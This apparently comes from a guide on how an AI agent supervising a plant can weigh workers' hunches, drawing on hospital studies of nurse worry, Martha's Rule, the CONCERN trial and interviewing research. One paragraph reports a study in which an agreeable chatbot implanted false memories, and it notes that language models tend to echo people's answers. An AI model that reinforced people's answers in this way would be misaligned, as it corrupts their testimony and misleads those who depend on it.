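A nurse who calls for help out of worry has gone further than one who records the worry on a form. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, studied 4,634 calls to the rapid response team at the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo in 2021 and 2022. The team is an intensive care doctor who arrives within five minutes. Staff could call because a vital sign had crossed a limit, such as a heart rate above 130, because a nurse was worried, or for both reasons. Worry alone prompted 1,263 calls, or 27%.

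No vital sign had crossed a limit in those calls, but the specialists who came to assess the patients moved 40% of them to intensive care. Few warnings of any kind have a predictive value that high. The figure was higher still, though, at 50%, when vital signs alone had prompted the call, and it was 37% when staff gave both reasons.

Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses call sooner, so the team can treat patients before they need intensive care. If so, the lower transfer rate is a success. But worried nurses may also call about patients who are less ill, which would lower the rate too. In that case, a worried call is weaker evidence of serious trouble than an abnormal vital sign.

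Some of the data suggest that worry brought help earlier. Six hours before the call, the three groups had almost the same average early warning scores, between 2.2 and 2.4. Patients in the worry-only group also received medication and procedures about as often as those in the vital-signs group, so the team was finding things to treat. However, a patient who is deteriorating fast can get much worse in six hours, and by the time of the call the vital-signs group had readings outside the limits, unlike the worry-only group.

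Patients who had both abnormal vital signs and a worried nurse went to intensive care least often. If milder illness were the whole explanation, they should have gone at least as often as patients with abnormal vital signs alone. This supports earlier help as an explanation, unless the result comes from how nurses recorded their reasons. A nurse whose patient's blood pressure has collapsed might not bother to add that she is worried, which would leave the worst cases in the group with abnormal vital signs alone.

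A statistical model in the study estimated that patients were 57% less likely to go to intensive care when nurses called for help out of worry alone. This doesn't settle whether the calls made the difference, because the model adjusts for the drugs, procedures and tests that followed, which an earlier call would change. Gentil and colleagues accept that their design can't establish cause and effect.

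The São Paulo records also can't give a likelihood ratio, because they leave out patients nobody called about. Some of those patients will have had worried nurses. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analyses 22 articles on what nurses mean by worry, and cites research in which many nurses didn't call the team even though they were concerned and knew the patient met the criteria. The 40% therefore applies only to nurses who were worried enough to call. Making it easier to call would probably lower the percentage but help an agent find more sick patients.

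### Staff, families and patients under Martha's Rule

In England, patients and families can call too. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after injuring her pancreas in a bicycle fall. Her family had told the hospital that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, lets patients, families and staff request an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

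NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, and separates them by caller.

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff, families and patients use the line for different things, so the figures don't show that staff are twice as good as families at spotting deterioration, or three times as good as patients. A nurse can first try the patient's own doctor or the ordinary rapid response team, so she will tend to need Martha's Rule only when a serious concern hasn't been acted on. A family may have no other number to ring. Many of the calls that didn't concern acute deterioration were about poor communication, delayed investigations or problems with medication.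 They count as false alarms in the table, but the callers may have been right about the problems they reported.

The totals matter as much as the percentages. Because families made so many calls, they reported 65% of all the deteriorations. A hospital that answered only staff, because their calls had the best predictive value, would have missed almost three quarters of the deteriorations reported on this line. Even the lowest percentage in the table, 20%, is higher than the pump operator's 17%, which was enough to justify sending a fitter to listen. Who is calling therefore hardly matters when an agent is deciding whether to send somebody to look, though it may matter when the agent is considering a drastic step.

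NHS England also compared the calls with early warning scores. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. For 1,816 of those calls (81%), the score would not have triggered a review. After 14% of those 1,816 calls, the patient moved to intensive care or other specialist care, and after another 55%, the patient's treatment changed in some other way.

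Families have less reason to ring when a score has already triggered a review. The calls therefore concentrate on patients whose scores stayed low and leave out many whom the scores caught in the usual way, so the 81% is not the share of deteriorating patients that scores miss. NHS England advises caution, and its purpose in publishing the data was not to compare warning methods. The more useful figure is 1,248, the number of calls in ten months that led to a change in care although the score would not have raised the alarm. Some of those changes might have happened a few hours later anyway, and the earlier problem of circularity applies here too, since a doctor who has been called out may be inclined to change something.

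As more people use the line, a smaller share of the calls concern acute deterioration. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) reports a share of 41% of 5,583 calls. Subtracting those from the later totals leaves about 26% for the calls made since. The number of deteriorations that callers raised still went up, from about 207 a month to about 257, partly because more hospitals had joined. As a warning line becomes better known, one would expect this pattern, with the most desperate people calling first and later callers being less certain. A manager who looked only at the percentage would think the scheme was getting worse, even though callers were raising more deteriorations each month.

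Use of the line has kept growing. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. Those later totals aren't broken down by caller. Hospitals in England admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so even the record month had only about one call per 900 admissions. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026), over 2,100 calls led to changes in treatment and more than 600 others led to transfers to enhanced care. Healthcare Today also reports that a three-year national study of how hospitals use the rule began in July.

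The accuracy of families' assessments remains poorly measured. The literature review *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* found only one study with original data on how accurately parents' assessments identify sepsis, which killed Martha Mills.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

Serious infection in children is a harder test of hunches than ward deterioration, because it is rare and at first looks like the minor illnesses doctors see every day. In 2012, Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues published a *BMJ* study of doctors who had examined a child and judged the illness not to be severe, but felt something was wrong. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors behind late hospital admission reports that the doctors' clinical assessments in this study missed six cases. Acting on gut feeling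 could have caught two of them, with 44 false alarms.

That makes 46 alarms, of which about 4% were right. As with the pump, whether that rate is acceptable depends on what is done in response to each alarm. Catching two serious infections would easily justify 44 unnecessary phone calls the next morning, but 44 unnecessary hospital admissions would be much harder to defend. The share caught is also uncertain because there were only six missed cases, so one child more or less would change it from a third to a half or a sixth.

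In the same review, the most likely triggers of the feeling were a history of convulsions and the parents' concern, and the child's appearance, breathing and drowsiness also played a part. So the hunch came partly from cues that a doctor can name when asked, and partly from another person's warning. If a mother is worried and the doctor then has a bad feeling, an agent that treats these as two independent reports will overrate the danger.

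Two other studies are less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections*, a small study in an emergency department, found that a clinician's sense of alarm did not by itself significantly predict a serious bacterial infection, although a sense of reassurance helped to rule one out. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* was much larger, covering 518 clinicians in England and 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child came back to the doctor.

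Perhaps the feeling added nothing to the symptoms the clinicians had already written down. But the antibiotics may also have worked. When a correct hunch leads to successful treatment, the child recovers and the hunch looks like a false alarm. The Mayo Clinic problem was the reverse, since a nurse's call could create the outcome that proved her right. An agent that pauses a process because of a worker's hunch will often be unable to tell whether the hunch was right, because a leak that would have started under full pressure may never start.

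### When intuition deserves trust

The results differ partly because people learn to have good hunches in some kinds of work but not in others. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) was written by two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on the errors of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, known for his on the intuitive skill of experts such as fire commanders. They found that they largely agreed. They argued that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular enough for the same events to reliably follow the same cues, and when the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People have nothing to learn from an environment without regularity, and if they lack feedback they can go on being wrong for years while growing more confident.

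Romero-Brufau and colleagues cite this work and argue that nurses meet the conditions, because they see the same kinds of decline repeatedly and soon find out what happened. In the Mayo figures, there was one suspected deterioration for every 63 patient-shifts, so a nurse with five patients would get this practice roughly every 13 shifts. The improvement after the first year also fits their argument. Byrne and colleagues add that worry depends on knowing the patient, which gives the nurse a baseline for comparison. On this view, a junior nurse on her third night with a patient has a baseline that a nurse with twenty years of experience who met him ten minutes ago lacks.

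The feedback nurses get on their hunches is still incomplete. A nurse learns what happened to a patient she was worried about, particularly if he stayed on her ward. She is much less likely to hear about one who seemed fine, went home and fell ill there. She therefore has more chances to learn that she was wrong to worry than that she was wrong not to.

### Do plant operators meet the conditions?

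There seems to be no equivalent of the Worry Factor study for plant operators, so whether to take their hunches seriously has to be judged by how well their work meets the two conditions. That depends on what the hunch is about.

An operator who thinks a pump sounds different from usual has good grounds for her hunch. The same worn part tends to make the same noise, and she has learned what this pump normally sounds like by walking past it on hundreds of ordinary rounds. She can notice a change without having seen a disaster, just as a nurse can notice that a patient has stopped chatting without having seen a patient die.

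She has less experience to draw on when she says what is causing the noise. In the invented pump example, 10,000 shifts produced 239 reports, of which 40 were real faults. At 200 shifts a year, that is about five reports a year and less than one confirmed fault. She may not learn even from those, because the fitter may open the pump a week later, when she is off shift, and nobody may tell her what he found. An operator who looks after thirty similar pumps and hears back about each of them could become very good at diagnosis, but without that feedback she could still be guessing at the end of her career.

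Her judgement of how dangerous the fault is deserves the least weight, especially when it is reassuring. If a certain kind of explosion happens at a plant once in 200 years on average, about 86% of operators with thirty years of service will never have seen one. Every time they decided that a smell or a rattle was harmless, they appeared to be right, and their experience would have been almost the same if such explosions were ten times rarer. Palmer's managers, too, had no serious leak to correct their belief that people would have time to react.

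An operator's alarm is therefore stronger evidence than her reassurance. When she says "I've never heard it do that", she is drawing on hundreds of rounds. "It always does that" may also describe the noise accurately, but it isn't evidence that the noise is safe. Doctors in the emergency department could learn when to feel reassured because they saw feverish children constantly and serious infections now and then. Explosions are too rare for a plant operator to learn this in the same way.

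Years of service are therefore a crude measure of whom to believe. The technician at Bristol had never seen a valve like the one he was repairing, so he was a beginner with that valve, whatever his record elsewhere. An agent would do better to track how long each person has worked with the equipment in question and how often they have learned the results of their earlier reports. The agent can provide that feedback itself by sending the fitter's findings to the person who heard the noise.

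Simulators give operators some practice with rare emergencies, but mostly with what appears on a screen. They are less useful for teaching the smell of a leak or the feel of a vibrating walkway. An agent that has learned only from its plant's uneventful records has a similar gap, and its low estimate of the danger is no better tested than the veteran's.

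## Asking for reports and drawing out the detail

An agent that waits for people to speak up will hear only a fraction of their worries. For a year, nurses on three Dutch surgical wards recorded whether they were worried about a patient alongside the patient's vital signs. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) reports that the vital signs were normal 18,727 times. A nurse was worried anyway on 605 of those occasions (3%), and called the attending doctor on 62 of the 605. More than half of the calls led to an intervention the patient needed.

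The study doesn't show how many of the other 543 worries warranted a call. Some probably concerned the same patient on successive shifts, and nurses can deal with some worries themselves. But if even one in twenty needed a doctor, that would be about 27 missed chances to help, compared with the 32 or more that the calls found.

Nurses in the study called more often as the early warning score rose. At the Mayo Clinic, where some of the charts were already abnormal, nurses called a clinician more than nine times in ten when they became more worried. The Dutch nurses mostly did not call when the chart looked normal, which is when their reports would be most useful to an agent that reads the chart.

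The researchers know about the 605 worries because they had nurses write them down. An agent can collect worries by asking people, and an answer that everything sounds normal is better evidence than silence. A worry that someone mentions only when asked is probably weaker evidence than one they volunteer, so an agent should count hits and false alarms separately for the two kinds of report.

### When to ask

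Under Martha's Rule, the English scheme for requesting an urgent review, staff ask patients at least once a day how they are feeling and whether they are getting better or worse, so concerns can come up without anyone having to phone. Between June 2025 and March 2026 the answers prompted 448 calls about acute deterioration. According to NHS England, 63 of those calls (14%) led to a transfer to intensive care or other specialist care, 296 (66%) led to another change in treatment, and 89 (20%) led only to advice.

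Care therefore changed after 80% of these calls, and after 71% of the 1,406 deterioration calls in which staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. These figures leave out calls that turned out not to concern acute deterioration and answers that never led to a call, so the 80% is not the predictive value of a patient's "worse". The number of calls is a better argument for asking. Patients rang the line themselves about deterioration 369 times in 19 months, and the daily question prompted more calls than that in ten months, though some calls may belong to both counts.

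Even so, 448 calls across some 200 hospitals is about one per hospital every four or five months. Ward staff presumably deal with most patients who say they feel worse, without calling in another team. Inconsistent use of the question may also keep the number of calls low. Staff had not asked it in 532 of the 2,386 deterioration calls. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) summarises an evaluation at three hospitals, which suggests that hospitals could use their wellness questionnaires more consistently. The evaluation also found that patients needed to hear more about what staff had done with their answers.

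On a plant, the end of a round is a good time to ask, while the operator still remembers what she passed. The start of a shift is another, because someone who has just come in from outside hasn't yet got used to the smells. An agent should also ask after it has changed something, such as the load on a pump, because its instruments don't show what the change sounded like. Constant questions tire people, so the agent should save its questions for moments like these.

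### The opening question

"Is everything all right?" is a poor way to begin, because the easiest answer is yes. The hospital question is better because it prompts patients to compare today with yesterday, which they can do better than anyone. The equivalent for an operator might be "What was different on this round?"

Changing one word in a question can lead people to report more. In a trial that John Heritage and colleagues published in 2007, 20 family doctors asked patients about further concerns after hearing their main complaint. Some asked "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" and others said "anything" instead of "something". Asking with "something" led patients to raise 78% of the concerns they had listed beforehand but would otherwise have left unmentioned. Asking with "anything" had no clear effect, perhaps because people often use "any" when they expect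 the answer no. Neither question made visits longer. The "something" wording encourages people to say more without suggesting what they should say, and an agent could easily adopt it.

After asking, the agent has to let the person finish. Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel reported in 1984 that doctors interrupted patients' opening statements after an average of 18 seconds, usually to pursue the first problem mentioned, and that only 17 of 74 patients finished. Voice software can easily do worse, because it often treats a short pause as the end of a turn. An operator describing a noise may well pause to listen to it again.

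Specific questions should come after open ones because they can put ideas into a person's head. The US National Institute of Justice gives police the example of a witness who saw a car. The officer should first ask what the witness can tell them about the car, then ask what colour it was, and avoid asking whether it was red. Once the officer has mentioned red, nobody can tell whether the witness would have said it unprompted.

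In the classic demonstration, from 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked all the students about broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group that wasn't asked about speed.

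An AI interviewer can make misleading questions more harmful. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues, including Loftus, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then had some of them answer questions that included five misleading ones. A chatbot built on a large language model produced about 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey did. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so the result doesn't show how every model behaves. But language models often agree with people, and an agent that replies "Yes, that does sound like a bearing" reinforces the person's answer in much the same way.

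Leading questions also make the answers weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator who smells a real gas leak calls it gas without prompting 60% of the time, and calls other smells gas 1% of the time. Her use of the word then has a likelihood ratio of 60. If the agent asks "Is it gas?", she might say yes to 90% of real leaks and 30% of other smells, a ratio of 3. The agent would get many more yeses but learn much less from each.

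An agent can lead a person's answers in a way a human interviewer usually can't, because it has the instrument readings. If an operator reports a noise and the agent tells her that the bearing temperature is normal, then asks whether she is sure, she may well withdraw a correct report. The agent should keep the readings to itself until she has finished her account, then share them if she wants to know.

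### Following up with a number or a list

After someone has described a situation in their own words, specific questions can bring out details they hadn't thought to mention. The best-studied list of such details comes from nursing. In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry about patients on general wards. They extracted 170 words and phrases, merged synonyms to get 37 signs, and sorted the signs into ten groups.

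| Group | Examples of what nurses notice |
|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, unable to finish a sentence |
| Circulation | Clammy, cold feet, a bit paler |
| Temperature | Shivering fits, fever |
| Mental state | Confused, drowsy, slower than before |
| Agitation | Restless, pressing the buzzer more often |
| Pain | New or increasing pain |
| Unexpected course | Not eating, not recovering as expected |
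| What the patient says | Feeling unwell, a feeling of impending doom |
| The nurse's observation | Quieter than usual, a look in the eyes |
| Knowing without a reason | A gut feeling |

Many of these phrases are comparisons, such as "paler" and "more often", so "Compared with what?" is one of the most useful follow-up questions. A nurse who says a patient is quiet has told an agent little, because some people are always quiet, but if she says he is quieter than he was this morning, she has reported a change and roughly when it happened.

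The review also shows how easily vague reports disappear from records. Interviews and other qualitative studies found nine of the ten groups, but the five studies that analysed calls to emergency teams found only seven. The three missing were the patient's own statements, the nurse's general observation and knowing without a reason. Nurses may seldom have called about these things, or they may have called, and they or whoever filled in the form may have replaced "he doesn't look right" with a more acceptable reason.

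The 18 studies can't show which signs predict trouble. Only five had nurses' worry as their main subject, and most looked back at cases after the event, so hindsight may have biased them. The researchers therefore turned the list into the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS), a tool nurses could use before anyone knew the outcome. It covers the first nine groups, and the nurses scored their overall worry separately.

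*Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 3,522 patients in one hospital. Nurses filled it in once a shift and whenever they became worried. Of these patients, 102 (2.9%) died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. The researchers measured accuracy by ranking pairs of patients, as the Mayo Clinic study did, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The nurse's overall worry scored 0.81, the nine signs 0.85 and the early warning score 0.86. The nine signs and the early warning score together scored 0.91.

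An agent that already has the vital signs would therefore go from ranking about 14 pairs in 100 wrongly to about 9 by asking nurses what they had noticed. The gain is substantial, but it comes from a single hospital and 102 events, and a model fitted to one hospital's patients usually does somewhat worse elsewhere. The study also left out patients who weren't native speakers and those without mental capacity, so it provides little evidence about patients who can't easily explain how they feel.

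Some of the nine signs probably add more information than others. In the later Dutch study, nurses ticked the breathing sign much more often as the vital signs got worse. An agent that receives oxygen levels and breathing rates would already have some of the information in that sign, but it has no instrument that measures the look in a patient's eyes.

A single number, like the Mayo Clinic's worry rating, is quicker to collect than a list and lets people report a hunch they can't explain. But a doctor can't tell from a 3 where to look, and two nurses may rate the same worry differently. A list gives colleagues something they can check, and Douw and colleagues suggest in their review that it could help less experienced nurses put a feeling into words. However, every item is a specific question, which carries the usual risk that people will agree to things they hadn't noticed, and the list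 covers only what its makers thought to include.

An agent can use both the overall worry rating and the nine signs. Adding overall worry to the nine signs raised the accuracy from 0.85 to 0.87, so the nurses' judgement seems to have included a little information that the list did not cover. It makes sense to ask for the worry rating first, straight after the open account, because a nurse who has just said no to nine signs in a row may talk herself out of a justified worry.

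Nobody appears to have tested a list like this for pumps or compressors. A site could build one as the Dutch researchers did, by collecting the words operators have used in old shift logs, merging the synonyms and grouping what is left. The list would surely include sounds, smells, vibration, heat, leaks and things out of place. The site would still have to compare each item with what fitters later found, because operators may mention things that don't predict faults.

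### A sample exchange

The operator who radioed at 3:20 a.m. said a pump sounded wrong and it might be the bearing. The agent could begin with "What are you hearing?" and wait. Suppose she answers that the sound is sort of gravelly, that it comes and goes, and that she doesn't like it.

The agent then asks how that differs from the pump's normal sound. She says the pump usually makes a steady hum, which she can still hear under the gravel sound. The agent asks where she is standing and where the noise seems to come from. She says she is in the doorway and the noise seems louder on the inlet side. The agent doesn't ask her to go closer, because a failing pump can injure someone standing beside it.

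The agent asks when she last heard the pump sounding normal, rather than when the noise started, because she can't know when it started and might guess to be helpful. She last heard it sounding normal on her midnight round, so the noise began at some point in the last three hours and twenty minutes, and the agent can search that period for anything that changed. It also asks what she can compare the noise with. She says the pump next to it is the same model and sounds fine.

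Next it asks whether anyone else has noticed. She says a fitter walked through at about two o'clock and told her it sounded like marbles. The agent asks who brought it up, and she says he did, before she had heard anything herself. The order matters because people absorb each other's memories. In an experiment Fiona Gabbert and colleagues published in 2003, pairs of people watched different films of the same event. Of those who then discussed it with their partner, 71% went on to recall details that only the partner could have seen. The fitter spoke first, so his remark is his own observation, but it may have made her listen more closely to the pump. The agent should treat her report as only partly independent, and ask him separately what he heard without repeating her words.

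Finally, the agent asks whether she noticed anything else tonight. She mentions that a contractor's hose is running into the cooling basin and that it wasn't there at midnight. She hadn't connected it with the pump. If someone is drawing water from the basin, the level at the pump's inlet may have dropped far enough to cause cavitation, which would explain the gravelly sound. None of the four instruments the agent checked measures the basin's water level.

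The agent reads her main points back in her own words so that she can correct them, and tells her what it will do next. The whole exchange might take two minutes. If she reports smoke or a smell of gas instead, the agent should leave nearly all of these questions until people are safe.

### What to write down

The record of this exchange should keep what the operator said apart from what the agent makes of it.

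| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| How it came in | 3:20, by radio, volunteered, with recording |
| Her words | "Sort of gravelly", "comes and goes", "I don't like it" |
| Where she was | In the doorway; noise seemed louder on the inlet side |
| Last normal | Midnight round |
| Compared with | The same pump at midnight; the identical pump beside it |
| Other people | A fitter said "marbles" at about 2:00, before she noticed it |
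| Something else | Contractor's hose in the cooling basin, not there at midnight |
| Her explanation | Might be the bearing |
| Agent's interpretation | Possible cavitation from low water in the basin; unconfirmed |
| Instruments | Flow, discharge pressure, motor current and bearing temperature same as yesterday |
| What the fitter found | Open |

If the agent stored only a summary such as "operator reports possible cavitation", an engineer reading it in the morning would think the operator had diagnosed the fault, when she had not. The agent could make the same mistake if it later read its own summary as evidence, because it would count its own guess as a second report that agreed with the first. A summary can also leave out a clue that nobody has recognised yet. At Palmer, if the log had kept only the mechanic's guess of sewage, someone would have sent a plumber.

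The agent should also record the wording of its questions, so that anyone can check whether "gravelly" was her word or the agent's. The site needs the last field, which stays open until somebody inspects the pump, to work out how often reports like hers are right.

### Worry that shows in behaviour

People also reveal worry through what they do. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that nurses write concerns in comments throughout the electronic record, but that colleagues rarely read them. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a number in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records offered nothing that stood out as much. The researchers therefore built CONCERN, software that estimates how worried nurses are from the way they chart, without asking them.

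Every hour, the CONCERN software analyses the last 24 hours of a patient's record for signs that nurses are doing more than the rules require. Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who checks one patient's vital signs every two hours on a ward where the policy is every six. Another nurse might hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 and is usually around 90. A rate of 60 is normal on most early warning scores, so the readings alone would raise no alarm, but the software can treat the nurse's decision as a sign of concern. It can also use the timing of observations, since those made at an odd hour suggest that somebody chose to make them.

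The software predicts whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours and puts a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. It doesn't sound an alarm. Clicking the icon shows the reasons for the score.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. They randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

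| First event during the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events happen in two groups, so 0.64 means that patients died at about two thirds of the usual rate, with an uncertainty range of 0.53 to 0.78 for the ratio. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. Patients went home slightly sooner. Rossetti and colleagues first reported that stays were 11.2% shorter, but Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, give a corrected ratio of 0.96, a reduction of about 4%.

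NEJM Journal Watch estimates from the raw death rates that the system would prevent one death for every 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit, because by chance 12 of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, against 9 of the 37 with CONCERN, and more patients die in intensive care. Applying the reduction from the hazard ratio, which adjusts for this difference, to the usual-care death rate gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients, which would still be a remarkable effect from showing staff a coloured icon.

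The way the trial counted deaths raises a more serious doubt. The analysis stopped at a patient's first event, so someone who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it could have lowered the death count without saving anyone. This probably isn't the whole explanation. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. They had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths, so even if all 58 extra patients had died in intensive care, more than half of the drop in deaths would remain.

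*CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a project summary by Columbia DBMI, the university department that leads the work, describes a further analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer from an ordinary ward. Fewer of these patients died if they came from a unit with CONCERN. Earlier rescue would explain that, but so would a tendency to transfer patients who were less ill. Yin and colleagues write that a rise in transfers may reflect earlier recognition and appropriate care, so it should not be counted as a harm in itself.

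The trial compared CONCERN with no extra display, not with an icon based on vital signs alone, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the nurses' worry and how much from giving doctors and nurses a shared reason to look at the same patient. Other systems have a poorer record. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital surveillance and found no clear evidence that any general type of system reduces deaths, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a benefit. They kept CONCERN out of their main comparison because it also covered intensive care. CONCERN's good result in one large trial is a reason to try the approach elsewhere and measure what happens.

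Reading behaviour has one advantage over asking: nobody has to put a concern into words. Columbia DBMI reports that CONCERN was followed by a larger fall in the risk of death among patients whose first language wasn't English. Subgroup results often fail to hold up, but this one is plausible, because these patients may have been the hardest for staff to hear from in the usual way.

### What would weaken the signal

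CONCERN depends on nurses being free to do more than the minimum. If a hospital told its nurses to check everyone every two hours, the extra checks that now mark out a worrying patient would no longer stand out. The signal could also be lost on a short-staffed ward, where a worried nurse may have no time for extra readings. The Columbia team has found that charting habits also differ between hospitals and over the course of a patient's stay. Other researchers reproduced the general approach on data from 208 American hospitals, but a new site would still need to check what counts as unusual there.

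Nurses might also chart differently once they know that software monitors their charting, for instance by taking extra readings to turn the icon red. There is also a risk of a loop, in which a yellow icon leads a nurse to check the patient more often and the software counts those checks as a sign of growing worry. According to Rossetti, the plan was to update the model every three months in case nurses changed their charting in response to it. An analysis partway through the trial found no need, so the same version ran throughout, but a year or so at each site is a short time for habits to change.

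An agent on a plant could look for similar behaviour. An operator who goes back to the same pump three times in a night, or keeps opening the same trend on her screen, may be worried about something she hasn't mentioned. She may also have an unrelated reason, such as fetching a torch she left by the pump. The agent shouldn't log her movements as a report, but they are a good reason to ask her an open question about how things seem in the pump house.

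Automation may be the greatest threat to the signal. If wearable sensors take the vital signs and an agent decides how often to take them, nurses will take no extra readings to count. A hospital could have good reasons for automating this work, but it would lose the evidence of its nurses' worry unless the agent started asking them.

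## Weighing a report against the instruments

An agent has to combine a report with what it already knows. At the Mayo Clinic, a worry rating of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the average patient's risk of transfer at 0.15% a day, or odds of 1 to 666. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 17.8 to 666, a probability of about 2.6%. A rating of 4 alone has a ratio of 40.4, which gives a probability of 5.7%.

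These results depend on the accuracy of the 0.15% figure. The study's own count of transfers implies 0.7%, and with that figure a rating of 3 or 4 leads to 11%.

Nurses also look at the chart before they rate their worry. Suppose a high early warning score has already multiplied a patient's odds of transfer to intensive care by 10, and the nurse then reports a 3. Multiplying by another 17.8 would count the vital signs twice, once in the score and again in the worry they caused. The agent needs a ratio for patients with the same score. If nurses worry about 60% of the high-scoring patients who are later transferred and 15% of those who aren't, that ratio is 4, and the odds are multiplied by 40 in total instead of 178.

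The 17% chance of a fault after the pump operator's report already reflects the normal readings, so an agent shouldn't lower it further because of them.

### How often a smell of gas is a leak

Few organisations outside hospitals publish what became of the warnings they received. Gas companies are an exception, since they have to respond to every leak the public reports. In Britain, people usually report a smell of gas, according to *Deferred repairs to public reported gas escapes*, a guidance page from HSE, the national workplace safety regulator.

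Cadent's *Delivering our safety commitment*, from the company that runs the national gas emergency line, gives some outcomes. In 2020/21 Cadent's engineers attended 328,698 reported leaks and linked about 68,809 of them, or 21%, to the company's own network. The share was also 21% the year before. The other 79% were not all false alarms, because they included faulty boilers, suspected carbon monoxide, meter problems and leaks from other companies' pipes. (Cadent's table gives 295,930 calls of this kind, which is impossible given the total. Subtraction gives 259,889.)

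The Irish Examiner's *Most gas leak reports responded to in 1 hour* covers 18,147 reports of gas leaks from the public in Ireland in 2012. Engineers found no leak in most cases, though in some the gas may have dispersed before they arrived. If the two countries are alike, between a fifth and a half of such calls concern a real leak.

That share is a predictive value, not a base rate, but an agent can still start from a probability of about 20% when a worker reports gas, then adjust for whatever else it learns. It should start lower at a refinery, where odd smells are common, and lower still for a smell that someone mentions only when asked.

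### What a normal reading is worth

A silent gas detector is evidence against a leak only to the extent that it would have sounded if there had been one. Suppose a worker reports gas, which puts the chance of a leak at 21%, and the site's detectors are silent. A leak could start at any of 100 equally likely points, and the detectors cover 30 of them, so they would miss 70% of leaks. They almost never sound when there is no leak. The likelihood ratio of the silence is therefore 0.7, and the chance of a leak falls only from 21% to 16%.

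| Leak points covered | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of a leak after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the detectors work. If there is a one in five chance that the whole system is not working, the 2.6% at 90% coverage rises to 6.9%, while the 16% at 30% coverage barely changes. Maintenance records matter more when coverage is good, because the agent is relying more on the detectors' silence.

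Coverage also depends on where the reporter is standing. If she is beside a compressor that no detector covers, and the smell is strongest there, the agent can infer almost nothing from the silence of detectors elsewhere, so the 21% doesn't change. If she is in a room where detectors cover nine points out of ten, their silence is strong evidence that she is smelling something else.

Several normal readings may be no stronger evidence than one. If four instruments each miss 70% of faults, and miss them independently, four normal readings have a combined ratio of 0.24. If all four miss the same faults, the ratio is still 0.7. The four instruments in the pump example shared a gap of this kind because none of them measured the water level in the basin.

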